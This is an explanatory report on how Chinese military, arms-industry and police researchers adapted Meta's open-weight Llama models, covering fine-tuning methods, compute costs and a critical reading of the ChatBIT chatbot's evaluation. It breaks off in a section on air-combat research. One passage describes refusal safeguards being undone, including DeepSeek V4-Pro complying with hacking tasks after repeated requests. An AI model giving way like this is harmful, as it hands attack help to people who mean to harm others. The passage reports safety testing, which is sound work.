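# Chinese Military and Laboratory Use of US Open-Weight AI Models

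## Open-weight models and how Llama reached China

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Meta, the US company that owns Facebook, has published open-weight language models called Llama since 2023. Researchers in China's armed forces, arms industry and police have adapted them. The practice became widely known in November 2024, when Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, described ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese army researchers had built on a Llama model. Commercial AI developers in China also built on US models and have since published stronger ones of their own.

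### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A language model computes which word is likely to come next in a text, adds that word, and repeats the step to produce sentences. The computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. They start out random. In training, software feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, compares each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. Before training, the model rates "harbour" no higher than "seventeen" as the next word after "the ship left the". Training makes it rate "harbour" far higher by changing only the weights.

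Training a model produces a set of files containing its weights. A model with 13 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) explains that the company reduced each one from two bytes to one so that the model would run on a single server. Anyone with the files, standard software and enough hardware can run the complete model, even if the developer keeps the training data and the training machines.

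The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. A user of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, sends questions to a hosted service and gets answers back. Some closed models can also be installed privately, but even then the customer doesn't get weights to copy and alter. The OECD found that more than half of the commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models) in 2025 were open-weight, with developers in the United States, China and France in the lead. Meta and much of the press call such models "open source". In ordinary software, that term implies a licence that doesn't limit who may use the code or for what. Meta's licences do set limits, so "open-weight" is the safer term.

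Meta's technical paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two stages of building a model. In pre-training, the developer trains the model at massive scale on the general task of predicting the next word. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions, suit human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding. Once the weights are public, outsiders can continue training the model. The model they start from is called the base model, and further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples is called fine-tuning. Meta mentioned that people had built a medical version of Llama that helps guide clinical decisions. Llama is the base model in that case, and the fine-tuning examples are medical, whereas a military version is made the same way with military examples.

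Distillation, another way to get capability out of an existing model, means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a developer might give the stronger model a hundred thousand mathematics problems, save its worked answers, and train the weaker model to produce similar ones. Meta did something similar when it used the 405-billion-weight Llama to improve the post-training of the smaller versions. Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, so it can also work on closed models, and a developer that never publishes its weights may still end up helping to train a competitor's model.

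### What a developer gives up on release

The developer of a closed model can monitor the requests that reach its servers, screen them with classifiers (separate programs that flag dangerous content), ban customers, fix weak safeguards, or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these measures in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and finds that a developer permanently loses them by releasing a model's weights, because each one depends on control over access. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, pass them on, and run them on private machines that the developer can't monitor.

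If an army institute downloads a model and moves it to a computer with no outside connection, the developer cannot learn what the institute asks the model, whether the institute has fine-tuned it, or even that the copy exists. Deleting the original from the web does not affect the institute's copy. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) describes this as the lack of a "kill switch".

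Some safeguards remain in a model after its weights are released. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can often reverse that training. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI asked again until it complied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates careful filtering of dangerous material from the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Filtering may help against someone trying to make a bioweapon, but it does much less to stop a military user from summarizing foreign news, because that task looks the same as civilian work.

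Customers value open weights for these same properties. A hospital can keep its patients' records in the building, and a business can rely on a model that its supplier cannot alter or retire. Meta advertised Llama 3.1 as something developers could run anywhere "without sharing data with Meta". An intelligence analyst in Beijing has at least as much reason to want that, because using a closed US model means sending questions to an American company.

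### The Llama releases, 2023 to 2024

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) announced the first model in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, under a noncommercial research licence. Meta initially decided case by case whether to grant access to applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories.

The arrangement lasted a week. The following Friday, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The security news site CyberScoop reported that the files spread quickly by torrent, a method in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing code and models. Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of the leak on the education site DeepLearning.AI. These could remove copies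 from particular websites but could hardly remove them from computers that already had them. Guzman (2023) noted in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that Meta said it would continue its open research practices.

By July Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, and it lifted its restrictions on access. Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on 18 July as free for research and commercial use. The download included the pretrained weights and versions that Meta had fine-tuned for conversation. The terms included an acceptable use policy, which listed forbidden uses. Fortune (2023) highlighted two further conditions. Any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release needed a separate licence from Meta, and nobody could use Llama 2 to improve other large language models, which ruled out distilling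 it into a rival model.

Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Meta trained the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using over 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and called it the first openly available model to rival the best closed ones. *Llama 3.1-405B*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of models, gives the claim some support, ranking the model second of the 67 that Epoch AI tracked at the time of release. By mid-2026 it had fallen to 169th of 248. Meta also reversed its rule on distillation, so developers could now use Llama's outputs to "teach" smaller models, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE put it. Downloads of all Llama versions had by then passed 300 million.

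From March 2023 a researcher in China could get a Llama model without Meta's approval, and from July 2023 could download a better one, Llama 2, from ordinary public sites. It is unclear which of the two ChatBIT was built on. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a November 2024 Reuters report by Pomfret and Pang, identifies the base as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 "released in February 2023", but February was the release date of the first Llama. ChatBIT's makers could have downloaded Llama 2 from a public site, but to get the February model they would have had to apply to Meta or use a leaked copy. Later releases also drew quick interest in China. In its eighth issue of 2024, the trade journal *China Outsourcing* carried an article on what Llama 3.1 meant for the country's AI industry.

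### The users in China

"China" covers several kinds of user here, with different needs and different evidence about them.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has both research academies and operational units. The Academy of Military Science (AMS) is its leading research institution, and researchers from two AMS institutes worked on ChatBIT. The operational units appear mostly as buyers. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a July 2026 notice in which the military specified a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for a cyber training facility.

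China's arms industry consists largely of state-owned conglomerates. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, a Jamestown Foundation study (Cheung, 2024), found that researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC and at an institute of NORINCO, which makes weapons for land forces, had worked with Llama. A third conglomerate, CETC, specialises in military electronics. Such firms win many of the military's AI contracts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied AI-related military procurement in 2025 and found that eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards were state-owned enterprises or defence-affiliated research institutions.

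Police forces answer to different authorities and want different things, mainly help with incident reports and large volumes of records. Cheung's example is Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province.

Universities are harder to classify. The top contractors identified by CSET included members of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the defence sector. The ChatBIT paper had authors from one of the seven, the Beijing Institute of Technology, but also from Minzu University, which is better known for the study of China's ethnic minorities. The PLA and the state arms companies count as military-linked, and so does any university or institute with documented defence work, but a Chinese address on a paper is not enough.

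The last group is the commercial AI labs, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). They train their own large models and sell to the general market. They might use a US release as a source of better starting weights, training data or a design to copy, whereas a police bureau needs a finished tool. They also supply the other groups, as the DeepSeek notice indicates, so a lab's gains can later reach the military.

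### Where open-weight models stand in December 2026

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the strongest models overall by some months; AISI measured a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks in July. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Amazon released a candidate, Ergo, eleven days later. It has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026), about 85 times as many as the Llama model behind ChatBIT. In Amazon's published comparison (2026), Ergo beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's internal tests but lost to it on eight of the nine public ones. On one of the public tests, Terminal-Bench Science, Ergo scored 21.3, Kimi scored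 35.7, and Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 70.2. Meta's recent open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, scored 1.0.

In the summer of 2024, a PLA researcher who wanted to run a strong model on their own machine had good reason to choose Llama. That researcher can now download a stronger model from a company in Hangzhou or Beijing, so the counterfactual gain from a US release is only its margin over the Chinese alternative. That margin depends on Chinese labs continuing to release their best weights openly, which they could stop doing. If they did, would US open-weight releases become a main source of AI capability for China's military and its labs, and how much could US limits on release change that?

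## How a downloaded model is adapted, and how much of the work the download saves

The value of a US release to a military user depends partly on how much work it saves. Adapting a model takes about six steps: the developer chooses a base model, prepares training examples, fine-tunes the model, sometimes trains it on preferred and rejected answers, compresses the result, and runs it offline. Military developers rarely publish the details, but EdgeRunner AI, a US company that makes AI for the American military, is an exception. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company turned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, into an assistant that runs on a laptop. Cheung found Chinese military and police researchers using most of the same steps on Llama.

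### The base model and the training examples

The base model has to fit the hardware and handle the user's language. The first Llama did badly on Chinese. Its Wikipedia training data covered 20 languages, all written in Latin or Cyrillic script, according to *LLaMA*, Meta's technical paper on the model (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). Its vocabulary was also a problem. A model handles text as tokens from a fixed list, and Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, counted fewer than a thousand Chinese characters among Llama's 32,000 tokens. The software split each Chinese character not on the list into three or four tokens. The researchers added almost 18,000 Chinese tokens, which cut one 28-character sentence from 35 tokens to 16, and then continued pre-training on 20 to 120 gigabytes of Chinese text.

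A larger vocabulary makes the model faster and lets it take in more text at once, but it may not improve the answers. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) compared models with and without the larger vocabulary and found no improvement on Chinese or English tasks. Newer US models also need less of this adaptation. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model scored 83.6% on a Chinese version of a broad knowledge test and 84.6% on the French version.

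Chinese researchers also found Llama short of military knowledge, since its training data was general-purpose. To fill this gap, according to Cheung, they collected military dialogue records, classified documents, live operational data and feedback from personnel. Documents are not much use for fine-tuning until they are turned into questions and answers. EdgeRunner automated this with three language models. The first summarised each document, the second wrote question-answer pairs from short passages with the summary as context, and the third passed, repaired or discarded each pair. This produced 1.6 million records. A developer with few documents gets a narrow set, and any mistake the third model misses goes into the training data.

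### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights requires a lot of memory because the training software has to keep several extra numbers for each weight. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the US AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much hardware as running the same model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. A model's weights sit in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. In the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, the developer leaves each original matrix W alone and trains an update to it, so that the adapted matrix is

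W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer sets r, called the rank, to a small number. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is at first identical to the base model.

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama, a typical matrix is 5,120 by 5,120 and holds about 26.2 million numbers. At rank 8, B holds 5,120 × 8 = 40,960 numbers and A holds the same, so the developer trains 81,920 numbers, or 0.3% of the original. The product BA is still a full 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, so every weight in W can change, but only in patterns simple enough for two thin matrices to express. After training, the developer can add BA into W, and the model runs as fast as before. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each new task from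 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Such a small update can store only a limited amount of information. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets when applied to all the model's layers, but fell behind once the data exceeded its capacity. The company estimates that an update stores roughly two bits per trained number and that text contains roughly one bit of information per token. By that estimate, 100,000 records of 500 tokens contain at most 50 million bits. A rank-8 update to all the main matrices of the 13-billion-parameter Llama has about 31 million numbers and can store about 62 million bits, so a dataset of that size should just fit. A wide mixture of tasks may be harder. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) reports that LoRA often does worse than full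 fine-tuning on such mixtures, partly because the trained update uses much less than its nominal rank.

Fine-tuning can also damage skills the base model already had. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a small language model on several tasks in a row. Performance on the earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But the model also learned less with LoRA, and its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning. The choice of method may matter less than these results suggest, because *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that full fine-tuning also causes less forgetting when the developer lowers the learning rate, so that each training step changes the weights less.

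Over more than 40 runs, EdgeRunner's engineers learned how sensitive the model is to the learning rate. In one group of runs that differed only in that rate, a tenfold increase raised errors on infantry questions from 35% to 515% above the final model's level. The final model, trained at a low rate, showed no statistically significant loss in 17 of 18 comparisons on general tests. The exception was school mathematics at the lowest reasoning setting.

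### Preference training, compression and offline use

Some developers add a round of preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and adjusts the weights to make the better one more likely. Cheung found Chinese researchers doing this to Llama with a method called direct preference optimization. The resulting model has the same knowledge but answers differently, for example more briefly or in a staff officer's report format. If the people marking the answers favour confident ones over correct ones, the training will make confident answers more likely even when they are wrong.

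The next step, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 13-billion-parameter Llama from 26 gigabytes to 6.5, but the rounding introduces errors. OpenAI stored most of gpt-oss at 4.25 bits per weight, so that the 120-billion-parameter version fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU) and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. To limit the loss of accuracy, the company did the last stage of training with the weights already rounded. EdgeRunner expanded the weights to 16 bits for its own training and compressed them again afterwards. PLA experts have an interest in this step because, as Cheung notes, they want models that work on frontline devices with little computing power.

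The compressed model then runs without a network. EdgeRunner measured speeds for gpt-oss-20b from 23 tokens per second on a MacBook Air, which is faster than most people read, to 262 on a desktop graphics card. OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 ran at 155. But an offline model goes out of date. The training data of gpt-oss ends in June 2024, and an isolated copy has no later knowledge unless someone supplies it. EdgeRunner's software lets users attach documents, finds the relevant passages and adds them to the question. An intelligence unit using this method would need a steady supply of new documents.

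### The compute that the download saves

A standard rule estimates the arithmetic needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Thinking Machines show in their derivation that, for each token, training uses each parameter, or weight, in three multiply-and-add steps. One step makes the prediction and two work out the correction. Each step counts as two operations, so training takes six operations per weight for each token.

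Pre-training the 13-billion-parameter Llama on 1 trillion tokens took about 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion = 7.8 × 10²² operations. Reuters reported that ChatBIT used 100,000 records. If each record has 500 tokens, fine-tuning the same Llama model on that many records for three passes means processing 150 million tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Converting operations into hours requires knowing how fast the hardware runs. Touvron and colleagues report that each of Meta's A100 GPUs processed about 380 tokens per second when training the 65-billion-parameter Llama, which works out to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

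| | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 1 trillion | 150 million |
| Operations | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPU-hours, estimated | 146,000 | 22 |
| GPU-hours, reported by Meta | 135,168 | – |

The estimate for pre-training is about 8% above Meta's own figure, which is close for such a simple rule. The fine-tuning estimate rests on more assumptions about the length of the records, the number of passes, and how efficiently the developer uses the chips, which is assumed to match Meta. But pre-training takes nearly 7,000 times as much computing, and no plausible change to those assumptions would close the gap. Forty trial runs would take about 880 GPU-hours, under 1% of the pre-training total. LoRA would cut that by about a third. Teaching the model more Chinese takes more computing than one fine-tuning run, but 20 gigabytes of Chinese text is only about 4 billion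 tokens, or some 600 GPU-hours for one pass. These figures exclude the work of collecting and checking the records, which is probably the larger expense for a military developer.

Downloading a model also saves the user from repeating the developer's failed experiments. Touvron and colleagues estimate that Meta used 2,048 GPUs for about five months to develop the first Llama models. Their electricity figure for the whole project corresponds to around 6 million GPU-hours, more than three times what the four final training runs took. The saving is larger for newer models. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours on the faster H100 chip to train gpt-oss-120b alone. A Chinese open-weight model of equal quality would save its user just as much.

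### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning is good for teaching a model vocabulary, format and facts. Cui and colleagues tested their models on C-Eval, a set of Chinese multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. The original 13-billion-parameter Llama scored 28.5%. Continued pre-training on Chinese text barely changed that, but a version then fine-tuned on 4.3 million instructions reached 41.5%. A gap of about ten points remained when both models were first given five sample questions with answers, so the fine-tuned model had learned more than the exam's format.

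Reasoning depended much more on the base model. The same researchers also adapted the 33-billion-parameter Llama, using a sixth as much Chinese text. It wrote worse letters than the 13-billion version but scored higher on numerical reasoning (84.5 against 61.5) and coding (84.0 against 67.5), with GPT-4 as the grader. The smaller model answered that a kilogram of cotton is lighter than a kilogram of iron.

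Later work mostly supports this. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. It explains that the model already had the ability from pre-training, and the examples taught it to write out its reasoning. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning on mathematics helped models recall facts the base model already contained. When the ability is missing, examples may not help. *RELIC* (2025) reports no significant gain from fine-tuning two small Google models directly on a task of applying grammar rules.

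Reinforcement learning looked like a way past this limit. The model attempts a problem many times, software marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts, about 9% more on one mathematics test with 128 tries. Training had made the models more reliable at solutions they could already find, but less likely to find some rarer ones.

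Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, traced part of the problem to the hardest questions. This kind of reinforcement learning compares a model's better attempts with its worse ones, so the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails. They had a teacher supply worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Later training can therefore add new reasoning, at least in mathematics, but here it did so with the help of a teacher's solutions. A military developer who wants the same gain needs a source of good solutions, which could be a stronger open model or a closed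 model's answers.

Worked solutions don't always help, either. EdgeRunner had the larger gpt-oss model write out reasoning for its whole training set, and every run that used this reasoning did worse. Plain questions and answers were better for adding military facts, which was the company's goal. On EdgeRunner's 5,000-question test of general military knowledge, the finished model made 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at the medium reasoning setting. That is impressive for a model that fits on a laptop, although EdgeRunner built the test with a version of the pipeline that produced the training data. On 142 questions that a former US Army cyber expert wrote from scratch, the model made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but the test is too small to rule out chance.

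OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biological and cyber attacks, using its own best training methods, to see how capable the model could become. It still fell short of the level the company classes as "High" capability. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result applies to one base model from 2025. A stronger base model would start closer to the threshold. For tasks such as finding software flaws, a military user would probably gain more from switching to a stronger model than from further fine-tuning.

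## What military, arms-industry and police researchers built on Llama

ChatBIT is the best-known military adaptation of a Llama model, and most public knowledge about it comes from one seven-page article in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. In that article, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama on about 100,000 dialogue records and compared it with another chatbot. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation both wrote about the article in November 2024. Both also described Chinese work with Llama on air combat and policing, and Jamestown also covered a study of simulated forces.

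### The ChatBIT team and its aims

Zhang and colleagues wanted a language model to help with open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports, websites and technical papers. They considered existing models too prone to hallucination, which means stating false things fluently, so they fine-tuned a model on military questions and answers.

Three of the six authors work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials are presumably the last three letters of the chatbot's name. They include the first author, Zhang Huaping. He runs a language-processing laboratory there and founded ICTCLAS, a well-known program that splits Chinese text into words, according to the institute's staff profile, *Huaping Zhang*. Wei Shunping is at Minzu University. Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei are at the Academy of Military Science (AMS), Geng in its Military Science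 Information Research Center and Li in its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology.

ChatBIT's author list looks more like a university laboratory's project with two military partners than the work of "AMS researchers", as Cheung describes it. The only grant the authors name came from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a city research fund. The project is still linked to the military, since two authors belong to the PLA and the intended users are military analysts. But it is weaker evidence that the PLA used its own money and staff to work on Llama than Cheung's description suggests.

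The training records were also less secret than they sound, because the team collected them online. Pomfret and Pang call them "military dialogue records", which could mean radio traffic or staff conversations, but "dialogue" probably refers to the question-and-answer form needed to fine-tune a chatbot. Cheung lists classified documents among the material that Chinese researchers have used to adapt Llama, but cites an article on policing for that list.

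ChatBIT's immediate purpose was to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information to people making operational decisions. Its developers wrote that they would explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making in the future. Some later accounts present these planned uses as existing capabilities. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, lists both the immediate and the planned uses as ones the developers claimed their model could support. The team tested only question answering, and answering a question about what a US Army laboratory does is far from helping a commander decide where to send a brigade.

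### Which Llama, and when

Published accounts disagree about the base model and the date. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but give the release month of the first Llama. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B", without a "2" and with the capitalization Meta used for the first model. The version of the Reuters story in Pakistan Today also omits the "2" and refers to an earlier Llama 13B. Cheung says the model is based on Llama 2 but describes one that Meta trained on a trillion tokens and introduced in a February 2023 paper. Both details match the first Llama.

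The base was therefore almost certainly the first Llama, although a researcher could write "LLaMA-13B" loosely and mean the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The Llama 2 label has persisted. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, repeated it nine months after the Reuters report.

The team used the first Llama as its base, so it had either Meta's approval or a leaked copy. Meta might well have approved a university laboratory.

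Cheung dates the article to March 2024, whereas Pomfret and Pang, and also Haver, date it to June. The March date probably comes from the article's identifier, which ends in "2024.03.08" and looks like 8 March. The 03 is the issue number, and the 08 appears to be the article's place in the issue. Other Chinese journals use the same pattern. *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has an identifier ending in "2024.12.033", where 033 cannot be a day of the month. A June date would also fit the third issue of a journal that appears six times a year.

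By June 2024 the first Llama was sixteen months old, and Meta had released Llama 2 and Llama 3. Some of that gap is the usual delay in academic publishing, so ChatBIT shows what a team could do with the model it had when it began work, probably in 2023.

### What the BLEU and ROUGE scores measured

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that US university researchers had also built on Llama. They scored both models on military questions with two standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE. ChatBIT did better on every score, by 2.4 points on BLEU, 3.2 on ROUGE-1, 2.3 on ROUGE-2 and 1.6 on ROUGE-L.

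Engineers designed BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries. Both compare a model's answer with a reference answer, usually written by a person, and count the words they share. In its simplest form, ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the model's answer. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both answers, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference.

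BLEU works in the other direction. It takes the words in the model's answer and asks what share of them occur in the reference, then repeats this for runs of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes short answers. It equals 1 when the answer is at least as long as the reference. When the answer is shorter, it equals e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the answer and r is the number in the reference. Without it, a model could score well by giving only the few words most likely to be correct. People usually multiply all these scores by 100.

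Suppose the question is when a ship sailed, and the reference answer is "the ship left the port on 3 May". One model gets the date wrong and answers "the ship left the port on 5 May". Another answers correctly, "it sailed on the third of May".

| | Wrong: "the ship left the port on 5 May" | Right: "it sailed on the third of May" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| ROUGE-2 | 71.4 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.5 | 25.0 |
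| BLEU | 70.7 | 0 |

All four scores are higher for the wrong answer because it shares seven of the reference's eight words. The right answer shares three, and no two of them are adjacent in both sentences. Over many questions such accidents partly cancel out, and a model with more knowledge will tend to use more of the expected words. But an intelligence analyst may care only about the date, and both measures give it no more weight than the word "the".

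This is a particular problem for ChatBIT because its team set out to reduce hallucination, and BLEU and ROUGE do not detect false statements that are fluent and use the expected wording.

The gains are also small. A rise of 3.2 points on ROUGE-1 means roughly three more matching words for every hundred in the reference answers. Some of that rise may come from style, since fine-tuning trains a model to copy the phrasing of its examples. If the test questions came from the same collection as the training records, ChatBIT would have matched the reference answers more closely than Vicuna even with no more knowledge of the subject.

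Cheung describes two of the article's sample answers, which are in some ways better evidence than the scores. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. Asked to explain two Chinese metrics for evaluating weapons systems, ChatBIT gave a detailed analysis and Vicuna a shallow one. One would expect these differences after fine-tuning on military text. But the researchers chose the examples, and two are too few to estimate an error rate. According to Cheung, AMS experts argue that such results show ChatBIT is ready for deployment in military question answering and operational support, but the test falls far short of showing that.

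Vicuna and ChatBIT both started from a Llama model, so comparing them measures only what the extra training added. To estimate how much Meta's release helped, the team would have had to fine-tune a Chinese model on the same records and compare it with ChatBIT.

A later Chinese study, *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, scored a model on picking out names, places, times and equipment in military text. For weapons and equipment, 90% of the items the model picked out were correct, but it found only 65% of those present. These figures are more useful to an analyst than a gain of 2.4 BLEU points because they show that the model rarely flags equipment wrongly but misses about a third of it, so someone still has to read the documents.

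### The "90% of GPT-4" claim

Pomfret and Pang also wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model when the ChatBIT team was probably at work. Cheung's account shows that the 90% figure describes Vicuna-13B. Many retellings applied it to ChatBIT instead, which made a small, narrowly tested chatbot seem nearly equal to the best American model.

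The 90% figure was already wrong when it reached the ChatBIT story. In March 2023, LMSYS, the group that built Vicuna, announced that its model had reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, whose standard version was weaker than GPT-4. LMSYS had used GPT-4 to grade the chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and described the exercise as non-scientific. Later accounts mistakenly said the comparison was with GPT-4, and then attributed the score to a different model.

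Even if the figure for Vicuna were sound, it would not apply to ChatBIT. Scoring a few points higher than Vicuna on military vocabulary does not show how ChatBIT compares with it at mathematics, coding or planning. GPT-4 was far more capable than any 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and nothing in the ChatBIT article suggests that training on 100,000 records closed the gap.

### Pineau's doubt and Cheung's reading

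Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what the team had achieved. Pineau had a reason to play down the case, because Meta was defending its policy of releasing weights. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the trillions of tokens are used for pre-training, which Meta had already done.

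Still, 100,000 records is a small dataset, even for fine-tuning. EdgeRunner used sixteen times as many for its American military assistant, and Cui and colleagues used 4.3 million instructions to improve Llama's Chinese. Fine-tuning on 100,000 records is unlikely to have turned a weak reasoner into a strong one, so Pineau's conclusion is more convincing than the argument for it.

Cheung told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts "systematically researching" open-source language models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. His claim is about the PLA's intent, so it could be true even if Pineau is right about what ChatBIT can do.

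There is good evidence that the AMS information centre where Geng works has taken a systematic interest in language models. Haver traces a series of articles from the centre, beginning in November 2023 with a study of how generative AI could help analysts follow foreign defence technology. Geng led another in August 2024 on AI in intelligence research. Three researchers at the centre, Wu, Guo and Hou (2024), judged in *The impact of multi-modal large language models* that models able to handle images and sound were not yet ready for direct use in their work. Their article appeared in the same issue of *National Defense Technology* as the ChatBIT paper. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), also at the centre, wrote about ChatGPT-like tools in command and control in *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限*. They expected large gains in intelligence capability but warned that the tools' limitations could lead to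 catastrophe. The centre appears to be working out what the technology is good for, with a fair amount of scepticism.

The words "especially those of Meta" are harder to support. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at an institute of the state missile maker CASIC, also wanted a model for open-source intelligence, but they fine-tuned a Chinese one from the GLM family. *大语言模型在军队信息服务工作中应用探索* (2025) describes another team's tool for helping officers and soldiers write up military news. The team chose ChatGLM2-6B, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and collected a little over 500 news items. Haver concludes that the PLA and the arms industry very likely used models from Meta, OpenAI and the international BigScience project alongside Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Tsinghua, Zhipu and Alibaba. A search limited to military papers on Llama misses the work on other models. A wider search finds researchers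 trying whatever models they could get, with Llama one option among several even in 2024.

Because such work takes few resources, it is also limited evidence of intent. Fine-tuning ChatBIT needed about a day on a single GPU, by the estimate given earlier for a dataset of this size. Collecting the records took more effort, but a university group could manage the whole project without any decision by senior officers. A programme that committed thousands of chips would be much stronger evidence of the PLA's priorities.

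### Air combat and simulated forces

In the arms industry, researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC published a study in October 2024 on electronic self-defence in air combat, in which an aircraft interferes with an enemy's radar to protect itself. In simulation, they combined Llama 2 with a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. Llama set the general strategy, and the agent adjusted it from moment to moment. Cheung reports that the combination raised reward scores by about 25 to 31%.

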